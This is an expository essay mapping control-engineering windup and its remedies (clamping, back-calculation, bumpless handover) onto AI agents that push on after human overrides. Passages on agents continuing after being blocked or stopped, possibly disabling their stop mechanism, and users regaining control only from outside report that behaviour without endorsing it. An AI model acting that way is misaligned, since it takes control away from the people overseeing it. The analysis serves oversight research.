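# Anti-windup control as a model for AI agents that push against human correction

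## Feedback control, windup and AI agents

Integral windup is a fault of automatic controllers. Many controllers keep a running sum of how far they have been from their target and use it to help set how hard they push. If something blocks the push, the sum keeps growing. When the block ends or the target moves, the stored sum keeps the controller pushing, sometimes at full force and in the wrong direction, until the sum drains away. Standard remedies freeze or correct the stored sum.

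AI agents are programs in which a language model pursues a task over many steps. Some agents have carried on after an override, which is when a person blocks an action, takes over the work or tells the agent to stop. This behaviour can look much like windup. If the agent is in the same condition as a controller that has wound up, part of the problem is how the system updates its internal record while someone holds it back, which control engineers have dealt with before. Otherwise, their remedies may do nothing or may hide a different fault.

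An obvious objection to the comparison is that a controller in a chemical plant contains nothing that represents the person who shuts its valve. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, distinguishes AI from ordinary engineered systems on the grounds that an AI system may hold a model of the mechanism that stops it and may act to disable it. An integrator, the part of a controller that does the summing, can do neither. Whether the comparison holds despite this difference depends on details, which are simpler for the controller.

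### The feedback loop and the lasting offset

A feedback controller is a device or program that compares a measured value with a target and acts to close the gap. Cruise control, for example, subtracts the car's measured speed from the speed the driver has set and opens or closes the throttle accordingly. The car speeds up or slows down, and the controller repeats the calculation with the new speed. The error is the target minus the measured value, and the actuator is the part that does the physical work, such as a throttle, valve or motor.

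The simplest rule makes the throttle proportional to the error, so twice the gap gives twice the throttle. The multiplier is called the proportional gain, written Kp. To hold its speed uphill, the car needs extra throttle, but a proportional controller supplies it only while there is an error, so the car settles somewhat below the target speed. In the textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) give the size of this lasting error for a test process whose target jumps by one unit. The error is 1/(1 + Kp), so a gain of 1 leaves half the gap, a gain of 2 leaves a third, and a gain of 5 leaves a sixth. Raising the gain further does not solve the problem, because the same process oscillates more and more and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

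An operator can remove the offset by hand, by adding a constant amount of throttle that exactly suits the slope. Operators of early controllers did this, and engineers called the setting the reset. The integral term does the same job automatically. At every step it adds a small multiple of the current error to a running total, which becomes part of the output. If the loop came to rest with some error left over, the total would still be growing and the output would still be changing, so the loop would not be at rest. Therefore, if the loop settles, it settles with no error. Åström and Murray point out that this holds even when the process is nonlinear, as long as it has an equilibrium.

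A controller with both terms is called a PI controller. Adding a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, makes it a PID controller. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers were PID. A controller needs the stored total to reach its target under a load that nobody measured in advance, but that total is also what winds up.

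### The control law and a worked example

In discrete steps the law has three lines:

- I ← I + Ki·e
- v = Kp·e + I
- u = v, cut off at the actuator's limits

Here e is the error, I the integral term, Ki the integral gain, v the output that the controller computes and u the output that the actuator applies. The cut-off exists because every actuator has limits. The University of Illinois lecture *Integrator Anti-windup* gives the examples of a motor that accepts between 0 and 3 volts and a car's steering, which turns at most 30 degrees to either side. When v is beyond a limit, the controller is in saturation. The loop is then effectively open, because the actuator stays at its limit however the measurement changes.

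Suppose Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.1, the actuator's limits are −1 and +1, and the total I starts at zero. Something then holds the error at 1 for 20 steps. The total grows by 0.1 a step, and at step 5 the computed output reaches 1, the actuator's upper limit. The first line of the law doesn't take the limit into account, so the total keeps growing. By step 20 it is 2.0, and the controller computes an output of 2.5 while the actuator applies 1.

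Then the target moves to the other side of the measured value, and the error becomes −0.5. We hold it there to keep the arithmetic simple, though in a real loop it would keep changing as the system responded. The right response is now a mild push backwards, but the total starts from 2.0 and shrinks by only 0.05 a step.

| Step | Error e | Integral term I | Computed output v | Applied output u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
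| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 21 (target has moved) | −0.5 | 1.95 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 35 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 | −0.5 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

For 15 steps after the target moves, the actuator pushes at full force in the wrong direction, and the push in that direction takes 35 steps to end. The proportional term alone would have given an output of −0.25 immediately. Throughout those 35 steps, the controller has the new target and computes the error correctly, but its output pushes away from that target.

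The delay depends on how long the block lasted. Each further step at the limit adds 0.1 to the total, which takes two steps to remove when the error is half as large. A block of 40 steps instead of 20 would therefore lengthen the delay from 35 steps to 75. IEEE's short reference article *Windup* lists the duration of saturation among the factors that determine how severe windup is, along with the integrator gain and the ratio between the commanded and applied output.

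Åström and Murray simulate a car with the same two gains. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second when, at second 5, it meets a six-degree slope, steep enough to saturate the throttle. The engine has only a little more torque than the slope requires, so the speed recovers slowly, and the running total of the error keeps growing until the car is back at its target speed at about second 25. The computed throttle is still above the limit at that point, so the car goes well past the target and settles at about second 40. The target does not change in this simulation, and the overshoot begins once the car has recovered its speed. A textbook chapter, *PID Control*, describes a case in which an operator lowers the set point (the target) after a period of saturation, and the actuator still stays at its limit for a while.

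### What windup requires

Windup happens only when a controller has a stored state that accumulates, something blocks the controller's output, and no information about the block reaches the stored state. Calerga's *PID Windup*, an interactive teaching module, attributes windup to integral action combined with saturation. The third condition is easy to overlook because it is an omission. The line that updates I does not include the applied output u. The engineering remedies all change this update, either by halting the sum or by correcting it with the difference between v and u.

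Sarhadi (2026), in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, treats windup as an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal states during saturation, and notes that it can occur even without an integrator, in systems with slow or unstable modes. This wider definition helps the comparison with AI agents, since no agent keeps a literal sum of errors. But the state of almost anything with a memory can stop matching the world while something constrains it, and if every such case counts as windup, the term explains very little. The worked example is persuasive because its state grows in one direction for as long as the block lasts.

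The block does not have to be a physical limit. Plants often run several controllers, each for a different purpose, and switch between them to keep a pressure or temperature within bounds, an arrangement engineers call an override. Kothare (1997), in *Control of Systems Subject to Constraints*, observes that actuator limits and switches of this kind both put a nonlinearity at the controller's output, and develops one theory for windup and for the jolt that can follow a switch. *PID Control* also mentions windup in a controller that shares its actuator with others through a selector, and in a controller whose subordinate controller someone has switched to manual. The comparison with AI is therefore literal on this point, because the theory of windup included human overrides well before anyone applied the idea to AI.

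A trade article on instrumentation.co.za describes what happens when someone closes an isolating valve in the same pipe as the control valve and leaves the controller in automatic. The flow drops to zero, and the integrator starts accumulating an error that the controller cannot remove. The control valve still obeys every command. A controller that compared its computed output with the position of its own valve would find no discrepancy until that valve was fully open, because the obstruction is further down the pipe. An agent could be in the same position when a tool accepts its request and a later step discards it without reporting that it did.

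### Faults that resemble windup

High gain can produce an equally strong push. If Kp is set to 2.5 in the worked example and the integral term is removed, an error of 1 gives a computed output of 2.5 and an applied output of 1, as at step 20. But when the error changes to −0.5, the computed output becomes −1.25, and the actuator immediately applies full force in the right direction. The two controllers therefore look the same while the block lasts but push in opposite directions once it ends. A University of Illinois slide, *Wind-Up Phenomenon*, makes the complementary point that the error may be small while its accumulated past is large.

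A feedback loop can be unstable even when its actuator has no limits, as with the proportional gain of 8 above. Windup can look like instability. In one simulation in *PID Control*, the control signal bounces between its two limits several times, but the swings die down and the system settles normally once the actuator stops saturating. The usual way to tell the two apart is to remove the limit in simulation and see whether the oscillation stops. The distinction is not always clear, because saturation can also make a stable loop unstable. In Sarhadi's simulation of an underwater vehicle, the controllers that did not account for the rudder's limits became unstable.

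Plain persistence is the behavior most likely to be mistaken for windup in an AI agent. A heater that keeps running in a cold room while someone holds the window open has not wound up, because it is only responding to the room being below its target temperature. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a test for this kind of persistence in language models. While a model was working through a series of sub-goals in code, the experimenters forced a false start on it and checked whether it could adapt. The model often finished the spoiled line with nonsense and took up the next sub-goal on the following line. This is good evidence that the goal survived an obstacle, but no evidence that the obstacle strengthened it, which windup would require.

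Persistence and windup differ in two observable ways. A persistent system pushes towards its current target, while a wound-up one may push away from it. The windup in the worked example also gets worse with every step, whereas an agent that merely has a firm goal should behave much the same after three refusals as after thirty. A report that an agent "kept going" after an override doesn't show which way it was pushing or whether the length of the block mattered.

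### What an AI agent is

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products in use, requires an agent to work with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals by breaking them into parts, change its surroundings through tools, and handle instructions that leave things open. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes a working cycle in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

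An AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text. The model can only write, so it acts through tools. When it writes a request in a set format, ordinary software runs the command, sends the message or fetches the page, and returns the result as text. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, passes on its requests, and decides when to retry, call a person or stop. The instructions, the model's own reasoning, and each request and result go into a transcript, which the model rereads at every step, though the harness may shorten it. The network's internal weights usually stay the same during a task, so whatever the agent carries from one step to the next is in the transcript or in files it has saved.

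Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write this as a control loop. If c is the transcript, a the action and o the result that comes back, then

- a(t) is a draw from π( · | c(t))
- c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t))

where π is the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, and f is the rule that updates the transcript. The transcript corresponds to the state of the system, the policy to the regulator and the tool results to the feedback. Wang and colleagues also mark a difference: the feedback is text, such as a compiler's error message, where a controller would have a number. A number with a sign tells the controller which way to push. A message needs interpretation, and Wang and colleagues describe models that ignore it and produce their previous plan again. That failure, which they call feedback blindness, yields repeated pushing with no accumulation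 at all.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, treating the harness as the controller and the model as an open-loop component that receives only what the harness passes to it. The paper reports that changing only the harness raised one model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The choice of boundary matters for windup because it determines which component must receive the information that an action was blocked. A harness may register a failed request several steps before the model receives any information about the failure, a delay the paper calls control lag. During this lag, the model acts on a transcript that does not show the failure.

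An agent's transcript might accumulate in the way an integral term does. The best reason to think so comes from *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), a laboratory report on an agent that tuned a trapped-ion experiment. The agent ran long cycles of adjustment and measurement well, but it kept refining settings within an approach that could yield no further improvement, and an operator had to redirect it. The model solved every one of the same sub-problems when it was given them in a fresh transcript. The report concludes that the framing of the task builds up in the conversation history and reinforces itself with each round. This looks like a stored state that pushes in one direction, but nobody was blocking the agent, so the case shows accumulation without the rest of windup.

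Wang and colleagues expect the same process to have the opposite effect, with the original instruction counting for less and the agent drifting from its goal as results and error messages pile up. Both effects can occur, so a longer transcript may strengthen the agent's course, weaken it or change it, whereas in the control law a positive error always raises I.

An agent can also carry the effects of training in its weights. Developers first train the network to predict text and then, for agents, use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of action found in high-scoring attempts more likely. A controller computes its error at every step of operation, whereas an agent in use normally receives no reward and acts on the policy that past rewards have shaped.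 If overrides during training affect the agent, the effect is stored in the weights and lasts through every later task. That effect can also favour restraint. Anthropic reports placing Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than make assumptions.

Agents can also get stuck in endless loops, which could be mistaken for windup. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that repeat model calls and tool calls forever because no effective limit applies to the cycle. The usual limits are a maximum number of turns, a time limit, a budget or a cap on retries. Unlike a controller in windup, a looping agent may do exactly the same thing on the thousandth pass as on the first, without accumulating anything, and a simple counter is enough to stop it.

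### Four kinds of override

People routinely override AI agents, mostly for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its programming agent Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because users wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% because the requirements had changed. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. These interruptions affect the agent differently and would have different counterparts in a control loop.

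**Blocking an action** stops one thing the agent tried to do but leaves it running with its goal intact. Claude's permission settings, for example, let a user mark an action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. The counterpart in feedback control is saturation. If blocking caused windup in agents, one would expect their attempts to become more frequent or more forceful as refusals mounted, and to continue after the agents no longer had a reason to make them.

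**Taking over** puts a person in the agent's place for a time. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes this from interruption because the user operates the browser or file directly. Of the ways to override an agent, this is the one most clearly shared with older machines. The taxonomy in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) covers cars, aircraft, insurance claims and warehouse orders, and one of its examples is a driver who takes the wheel until the car has passed a construction site. In a control loop, the equivalent is switching to manual. The danger is that the automatic controller later resumes with the state it had before the person stepped in. Similarly, a wound-up agent would resume its old plan and might undo the person's work.

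**Changing the goal** corresponds to moving the controller's target, as at step 21 of the worked example. There the new target replaces the old one completely, and only the integral term still reflects past errors. An agent's transcript usually keeps the old instruction and the work done towards it, and adds the new instruction underneath. Unlike a controller, the policy therefore still has access to the old goal, and continued work on that goal could come from misreading which instruction applies as easily as from any build-up.

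**Stopping** ends or suspends the run. A controller without power has no output, and an agent whose process has ended takes no actions, so windup can appear only if the run resumes from a saved transcript. A "stop" message in the transcript, however, halts the agent only if the policy responds to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning that the agent cannot tamper with, and for graded steps from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination. It also calls for people to be able to reverse an agent's actions, which repairs their effects but does not change the agent's state. Current products often fall short of these recommendations. In the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects, users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through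 a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police who entered the apartment.

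## Clamping, back-calculation and bumpless handover in engineering

In the worked example, a 20-step block left the controller with a sum of 2.0, and the push in the wrong direction took 35 steps to end. Engineers have three standard remedies. Clamping stops the sum from growing during saturation. Back-calculation lets it grow but pulls it back towards a value that fits the applied output. Bumpless handover resets it when a person returns control to the controller.

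The remedies are simple because the controller stores very little. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) restates the classical result that a digital PID controller is exactly a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) whose memory holds only the running sum of errors and the last error. The PI controller in the example needs only the sum. An engineer can read that number, work out what it should be and overwrite it.

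### Clamping

The most common form of clamping, conditional integration, adds a test to the first line of the control law. The controller calculates the new sum and the output that sum would produce. If that output is beyond a limit and the error is pushing it further past that limit, the controller keeps the old sum.

In the example the sum reaches 0.5 at step 5, when the output is exactly 1. Step 6 would raise the sum to 0.6 and the output to 1.1, so the controller discards the addition, and the sum is still 0.5 at step 20. When the error changes to −0.5, the sum falls to 0.45 and the output to 0.20, a fifth of full force. The output then falls by 0.05 a step and reaches zero at step 25. The wrong-way push now takes 5 steps to end instead of 35. The length of the block no longer matters, since a block of 40 or 4,000 steps would also leave the sum at 0.5.

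Those 5 steps remain because the controller built up the 0.5 before saturation, while its output still had its full effect. An identical controller with no actuator limit would have the same sum at step 5. Clamping removes only the buildup caused by saturation, and some delay after a change of target is normal with integral action.

Hall, Hodel and Hung, in *Variable Structure PID Control to Prevent Integrator Windup*, compare three versions of clamping on a simulated electric furnace. The simplest puts a fixed cap on the sum. With a cap of 1.0, the sum in the worked example stops at step 10, and the wrong-way push takes 15 steps to end. Sarhadi gives 50% to 80% of the actuator's capacity as a typical cap. A cap that is too low brings back the offset that the integral term was meant to remove. If a load needs a steady output of 0.7 and the cap is 0.5, the proportional term has to supply the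 other 0.2, which takes a lasting error of 0.4.

Another version freezes the sum whenever the output is beyond a limit, regardless of the error's sign. This can leave the controller stuck at the limit. Suppose the sum is 0.9 when someone lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.3, and the error then becomes −0.5. The computed output is 0.65, which is above the new limit, so the sum stays frozen and the actuator keeps applying 0.3 for as long as the error stays at −0.5. The remaining version prevents this by freezing the sum only when the error would push the output further past the limit, as in the test described above, so a negative error can still reduce the sum while the output is above the upper limit.

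### Back-calculation

Back-calculation changes the first line of the law to

- I ← I + Ki·e + Kt·(u − v)

where u is the applied output, v the computed output and Kt the correction gain. Within the limits u equals v, so the extra term is zero and the controller works as before. Above the upper limit u − v is negative and lowers the sum, and below the lower limit it is positive and raises it.

With Kt = 0.5, the error adds 0.1 to the sum at every step during the block, while the correction removes half of the excess output. The two balance when the excess is 0.2, so the computed output settles at 1.2 and the sum at 0.7. Hall and colleagues describe the error and the correction as having to "fight" one another, and the result is a compromise between them. When the error changes to −0.5, the computed output drops to 0.40, which is within the limits. The correction then stops, the sum falls by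 0.05 a step, and the wrong-way push ends after 9 steps.

| Remedy | Sum at step 20 | Output at step 21 | Steps until the wrong-way push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 35 |
| Sum capped at 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Back-calculation, Kt = 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 15 |
| Back-calculation, Kt = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 9 |
| Conditional integration | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5 |

The back-calculation rows use the gap between u and v from the current step, which requires solving for the sum and the output together. Programs usually use the gap from the previous step. *DiffLoop* (2021), a method for tuning PID controllers automatically, does this, as does *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026), a review and simulation study. In the example, using the previous step's gap makes back-calculation apply one last correction of 0.1 at step 21, and the push ends after 7 steps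 instead of 9. The delay makes conditional integration worse, because the sum reaches 0.6 before the controller detects the saturation and stays frozen for a step after the saturation has ended. The push therefore takes 8 steps instead of 5.

### Choosing the tracking time constant

Engineers usually express the strength of the correction as a time, the tracking time constant Tt. The gain per step is the sampling interval divided by Tt, so a gain of 0.5 means a tracking time constant of 2 steps. According to a control textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University, the correction turns the integrator into a first-order lag with this time constant during saturation. Past inputs then fade gradually instead of being kept in full. If the error added nothing more, the excess would shrink to about 37% of its size in one tracking time constant.

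Setting Tt to the sampling interval gives a gain of 1, which removes the whole excess at every step. Caparroz and colleagues call this instantaneous back-calculation or control signal clamping. They use "integrator clamping" for conditional integration, so "clamping" can refer to either method. If the program uses the previous step's gap, gains above 1 overcorrect. With a gain of 2.5, the computed output in the example keeps jumping from one side of the limit to the other throughout the block.

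A very short time constant also leaves the controller vulnerable to a false reading, because it corrects the sum just as quickly when the saturation isn't genuine. Suppose the controller is holding a steady load with a sum of 0.5 and no error, and for one step a faulty sensor reports an error of 3. The computed output jumps to 2.3, 1.3 above the limit. With a gain of 1, the next correction takes the sum down to −0.5, and the controller drops the load and pushes the other way. With a gain of 0.5 the sum falls to 0.15, and with a gain of 0.2 it ends at 0.54, close to where it started.

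For a PI controller, engineers usually set Tt equal to the integral time, Kp/Ki. In the example this is 5 steps, which gives the gain of 0.2 in the table. *Control problem in millimeter-wave adaptive optics* (2026) also suggests this setting. For a full PID controller, Tt is usually the geometric mean of the integral and derivative times.

Caparroz and colleagues tested these rules in simulation on processes that respond gradually after a delay. When a temporary disturbance had caused the saturation, the best Tt was always shorter than the integral time. They fitted a formula for cases in which nobody knows how long the disturbance will last:

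- Tt/Ti = 1.5·R − 0.63·x − 0.3

Here Ti is the integral time, R is the share of the required change in output that lies beyond the limit, and x is the time constant of the controlled loop divided by that of the process alone. With x at 0.2, the formula gives a Tt of about 0.77 Ti when R is 0.8 and about 0.02 Ti when R is 0.3, which makes the correction nearly instantaneous. In one of their simulations, a fuller version of the rule reduced the accumulated absolute error by 38% compared with the usual choice.

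The results could be reversed when the target changed. On slow processes with little delay and an aggressive controller, instantaneous back-calculation gave an accumulated error up to 65% higher than the usual rule. It leaves saturation early, which gives up some of the full-force push that would have brought the process to its new target sooner. When the delay was as long as the process's time constant, the quick methods were better by up to 7%. The methods differed most when the actuator could not reach the target. The worst method could then be 15 times worse than the best, and slow back-calculation usually did best. Caparroz and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Their results also show that some stored push is useful when the controller was right to push hard.

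*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a learning algorithm to choose the anti-windup correction gain along with the controller's other gains. If the output never reaches a limit during training, the correction gain has no effect, so the algorithm leaves it at its initial value. Training therefore had to include target changes large enough to saturate the actuator. An engineer tuning by hand also has to saturate the actuator, because the correction can't be judged from operation within the limits.

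### The sign error

The correction must reduce the excess. If a programmer reverses its sign, back-calculation becomes positive feedback and the excess keeps growing. In the worked example, with a gain of 0.5 and a correction based on the previous step's gap, the excess would be 0.1 at step 6, 0.25 at step 7 and about 87 at step 20. When the error changes to −0.5, the error subtracts 0.05 from the sum while the reversed correction adds more than 43. The actuator therefore never leaves its upper limit, whereas an unprotected controller would have recovered after 35 steps.

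The mistake is easy to make because authors define the gap in opposite directions. Sarhadi defines it as the computed output minus the applied output and subtracts it. Caparroz and colleagues define it as the applied output minus the computed output and add it in their equation for ordinary back-calculation. But in their program listing for a new hybrid method, they keep that definition and subtract the gap, so a controller built from the listing would drive itself further past the limit. The hybrid method does well in their simulations, so the error is probably only in the printed listing.

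Papers also use the symbol K_aw differently. Sarhadi multiplies the gap by K_aw, so a larger value strengthens the correction. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) divides by K_aw, so a larger value weakens the correction.

Checking only the actuator won't reveal a reversed sign while the block lasts, because the actuator applies exactly 1 whether the computed output is 1.2 or 88. To detect the error, an engineer has to log the computed output or end the block and observe the response.

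### Bumpless handover

Clamping and back-calculation deal with limits on the output. When a person takes over, they can apply any output within those limits, and the controller's sum may be unrelated to it.

Suppose someone takes over after step 20, holds the output at −0.2, and hands back control while the error is −0.5. An unprotected controller that had kept its sum of 2.0 would compute 1.70, and the actuator would jump from −0.2 to its upper limit of 1. Clamping during the earlier block would have left the sum at 0.5, so the output would still jump, but only to 0.20. If the unprotected controller had instead kept adding up the error through 100 steps of manual control, its sum would have fallen from 2.0 to −3.0, and the actuator would go to full output in the opposite direction.

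Bumpless handover calculates the sum that fits the person's output. The control law is v = Kp·e + I, so the program sets

- I = u − Kp·e = −0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.05

It skips the usual addition on this one step, so the controller's first output is −0.25 + 0.05 = −0.2, the same as the person was applying. The normal law resumes on the next step. If the error is still −0.5, the sum falls to 0 and the output to −0.25.

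Another way to get this result is the velocity form of the control law, in which the controller computes only the change in output and adds it to the actuator's current position. In their review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) point out that the actuator's position then carries the integral state, which simplifies the handover. In the example, the first change would be −0.05, taking the output smoothly from −0.2 to −0.25. One drawback, which Lawrence and colleagues mention, is that noise added to one output carries over into all the later ones.

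Back-calculation can also prepare for the handover if the program uses the person's output as u. With Kt at 0.5 and the error at −0.5, the computed output settles at −0.3, fairly close to the person's −0.2. A small bump remains because the program keeps adding the error to the sum throughout.

Bumpless handover prevents a jump in the output, but the controller can still move away from the person's setting afterwards. The target is unchanged, so if the error persists, the output moves away from −0.2 by 0.05 a step. If the person chose −0.2 for a reason that the sensor cannot measure, the controller will gradually undo that choice. Some controllers therefore also set the target to the current measured value during manual operation. The error at the switch is then zero, the correct sum is −0.2, and the output stays where the person left it until someone sets a new target.

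The person's last output is not always the best place for the controller to start. When a pump stops and later restarts with the same load, the controller may do better to resume from its output from before the stop, because the manual setting was for a plant that was not running.

### From a 1967 algorithm to a general method

Fertik and Ross published a digital control algorithm with an anti-windup feature in 1967. Hall and colleagues call it the earliest treatment they know of, and Lawrence and colleagues credit it with back-calculation.

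Hanus wrote about preventing windup in 1980, and in 1987 he and two colleagues presented the conditioning technique as a general method for both windup and bumpless transfer. The controller works out the target that would have made it compute exactly the output the actuator applied, then updates its stored state as if that had been the target. At step 6 of the example, the sum is 0.5 and the actuator can apply only 1. An error of 0.83 would have produced that output, so the controller adds 0.083 to its sum instead of 0.1. Over the remaining steps, the sum follows exactly the same path as under back-calculation with a gain of 0.2, so for this controller conditioning is equivalent to back-calculation with the usual tracking time constant.

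Such overlaps led to attempts at a common theory. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviews several ad hoc schemes and gives a general procedure that unifies them. Conditional integration fits less easily into the theory. Hall and colleagues note that the framework later researchers built for anti-windup and bumpless transfer requires a linear controller, and switching the integrator on and off makes the controller nonlinear.

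### Designs with a proof of stability

The classical remedies do not guarantee that the whole loop remains stable, so engineers tune them and check the result in simulation. Later researchers looked for corrections that they could prove would keep the loop stable. *A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2009) divides the main approaches into direct linear anti-windup and model recovery anti-windup.

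In both, the engineer first designs an ordinary controller as if the actuator had no limits, then adds a compensator that takes the gap between the computed and applied outputs as its input. Without saturation the gap is zero and a compensator at rest has no effect, so the original controller works exactly as designed. Pszczolkowski, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup Flight Control Design for Agile Aerospace Vehicles*, list this as the first aim of anti-windup design. The others are a stable operating point that the system returns to from every state it is likely to meet, a bounded response to the expected disturbances, and an eventual return to the response the system would have had without limits.

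**Direct linear anti-windup** extends back-calculation, which feeds the gap only into the integrator. The direct method can feed the gap into every stored state of the controller and into its output, with a separate gain for each. This requires access to the controller's internal states.

**Model recovery anti-windup** leaves those states alone. It runs a model of the plant beside the real one and feeds it the part of the command that the actuator could not apply. If the controller asks for 2.5 and the actuator applies 1, the model receives the missing 1.5 and works out how much further the plant would have moved. In the form that Sarhadi gives, with slightly different symbols,

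- ż = (A + B·F)·z + B·(w − u)
- w = v − F·z

Here z is the state of the model and ż its rate of change, A describes how the plant evolves by itself, B describes the effect of the actuator, w is the command sent to the actuator, and F is a gain that the engineer chooses. The compensator adds the model's output to the real measurement before the controller receives it. If x is the plant's real state, adding the equations for x and z shows that x + z moves exactly as the plant would have moved if the actuator had applied v in full. The block therefore doesn't affect the signal the controller receives, and the integral term has nothing extra to accumulate. F brings z to zero, so the real plant catches up with the ideal one. During saturation, the controller works from a measurement that is deliberately wrong about the real plant.

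To prove stability, engineers usually look for an energy-like quantity, a quadratic function of the system's state, that always decreases while no disturbance acts. They don't need to model the actuator's exact behaviour. They need only the fact that, under saturation, the gap between the command and the actuator's output has the same sign as the command and is never larger in magnitude. A computer can then search for correction gains that satisfy the resulting inequalities and keep the effect of disturbances as small as possible.

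These proofs hold only if the loop is already stable when the actuator stays within its limits, the mathematical model describes the plant well enough, and the compensator receives the real gap. Pszczolkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume the controller has accurate values for the actuator's limits, which it may not have on real hardware. If the correction feeds directly into the output, the output and the gap depend on each other, so the designer must also make sure that they have a single solution at every moment. No compensator can bring a system to a target that would permanently require more than the actuator can supply.

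The remaining condition is that the plant is stable by itself. Such a plant settles without control input, so a weak actuator only slows its recovery. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (2025) proves that, for these plants, its correction keeps the integrator's state within bounds and the loop stable.

An unstable plant moves away from its target by itself, and a limited actuator can hold it only within a certain distance. Suppose the plant's distance from its target grows by 20% at every step, and the actuator can add or subtract at most 1. From a distance of 4, the plant would drift to 4.8, but a full push brings it back to 3.8. From 6, it would drift to 7.2, and a full push leaves it at 6.2, further away than before. Beyond a distance of 5, no controller with this actuator can bring the plant back, however well it manages its memory.

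For unstable plants a proof can therefore give only a regional guarantee, which holds for a stated set of starting states and for disturbances up to a stated size. *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) provides a set of states from which the system is certain to return to rest. It also gives a way to compute the correction gain by convex optimisation, a type of search in which any locally best answer is also the best overall. A regional guarantee can also be useful for a stable plant, because limiting the size of the disturbances may allow a tighter bound on their effect.

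Borderline plants, which neither settle nor run away, also cause trouble. An underwater vehicle, for example, keeps the heading it had after its last turn. Sarhadi notes that typical modern methods may not apply directly to such a vehicle because its dynamics don't meet their requirements, though more advanced versions exist.

More complex designs do not always perform much better. Pszczolkowski and colleagues simulated the pitch control of a fast, fin-steered vehicle after a large disturbance, with limits on how far and how quickly the fins could move. The integrator-only version used one gain, and the direct method used three. Both had the same bound on the effect of disturbances at the level they designed for. The direct method kept its bound better as disturbances grew, but the two behaved very similarly in the simulated flight. Model recovery brought the pitch angle back slightly faster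 but with a higher pitch rate, and the method they used to tune it did not provide the same stability guarantee.

### Tests on joints, rudders and buildings

Recent simulations support the classical remedies. Mishra and colleagues compared a robot joint with and without back-calculation under tight motor limits, and present the effect as response curves. Their best-known figure, a fall in median tracking error from 0.687 to 0.470, comes from a different experiment, in which they retuned all three controller gains and raised the integral gain from 1 to 25. Neither controller saturated in that experiment's median trial, so the improvement is weak evidence for anti-windup.

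Sarhadi's underwater vehicle gives clearer evidence. Its rudder could turn at most 20 degrees to either side and move at no more than 30 degrees a second. The speed limit causes rate saturation, in which the rudder can reach the commanded position but not in time. Sarhadi fed the difference between the commanded and actual rudder positions back into two simple controllers, adding one gain to each. This kept both stable in the test that destabilised the uncorrected versions. They also followed the target heading slightly better than model predictive control, a more demanding method that repeatedly plans ahead within the rudder's limits. The predictive controller moved the rudder less and tolerated a much longer delay, 1.45 seconds against 0.12 and 0.37 for the simple controllers.

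One of the two simple controllers had no integral term, so Sarhadi applied the correction directly to its output. That controller shows that windup can occur in practice without an integrator.

In buildings, windup often begins when someone turns the heating off for the night but leaves its controller running. The room cools, the controller signals for more heat, and its error sum grows for hours, although no valve setting could warm the room. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a shutdown from 22:00 to 06:00 with the target left at 21 °C. With their settings, each degree of average error overnight adds about 15 times the valve's full travel to the sum. After the restart, the valve stayed fully open, and the room overshot its target by more than 6 degrees and had not recovered when the simulation ended. Back-calculation and switching the controller off with the heating each kept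 the overshoot below half a degree.

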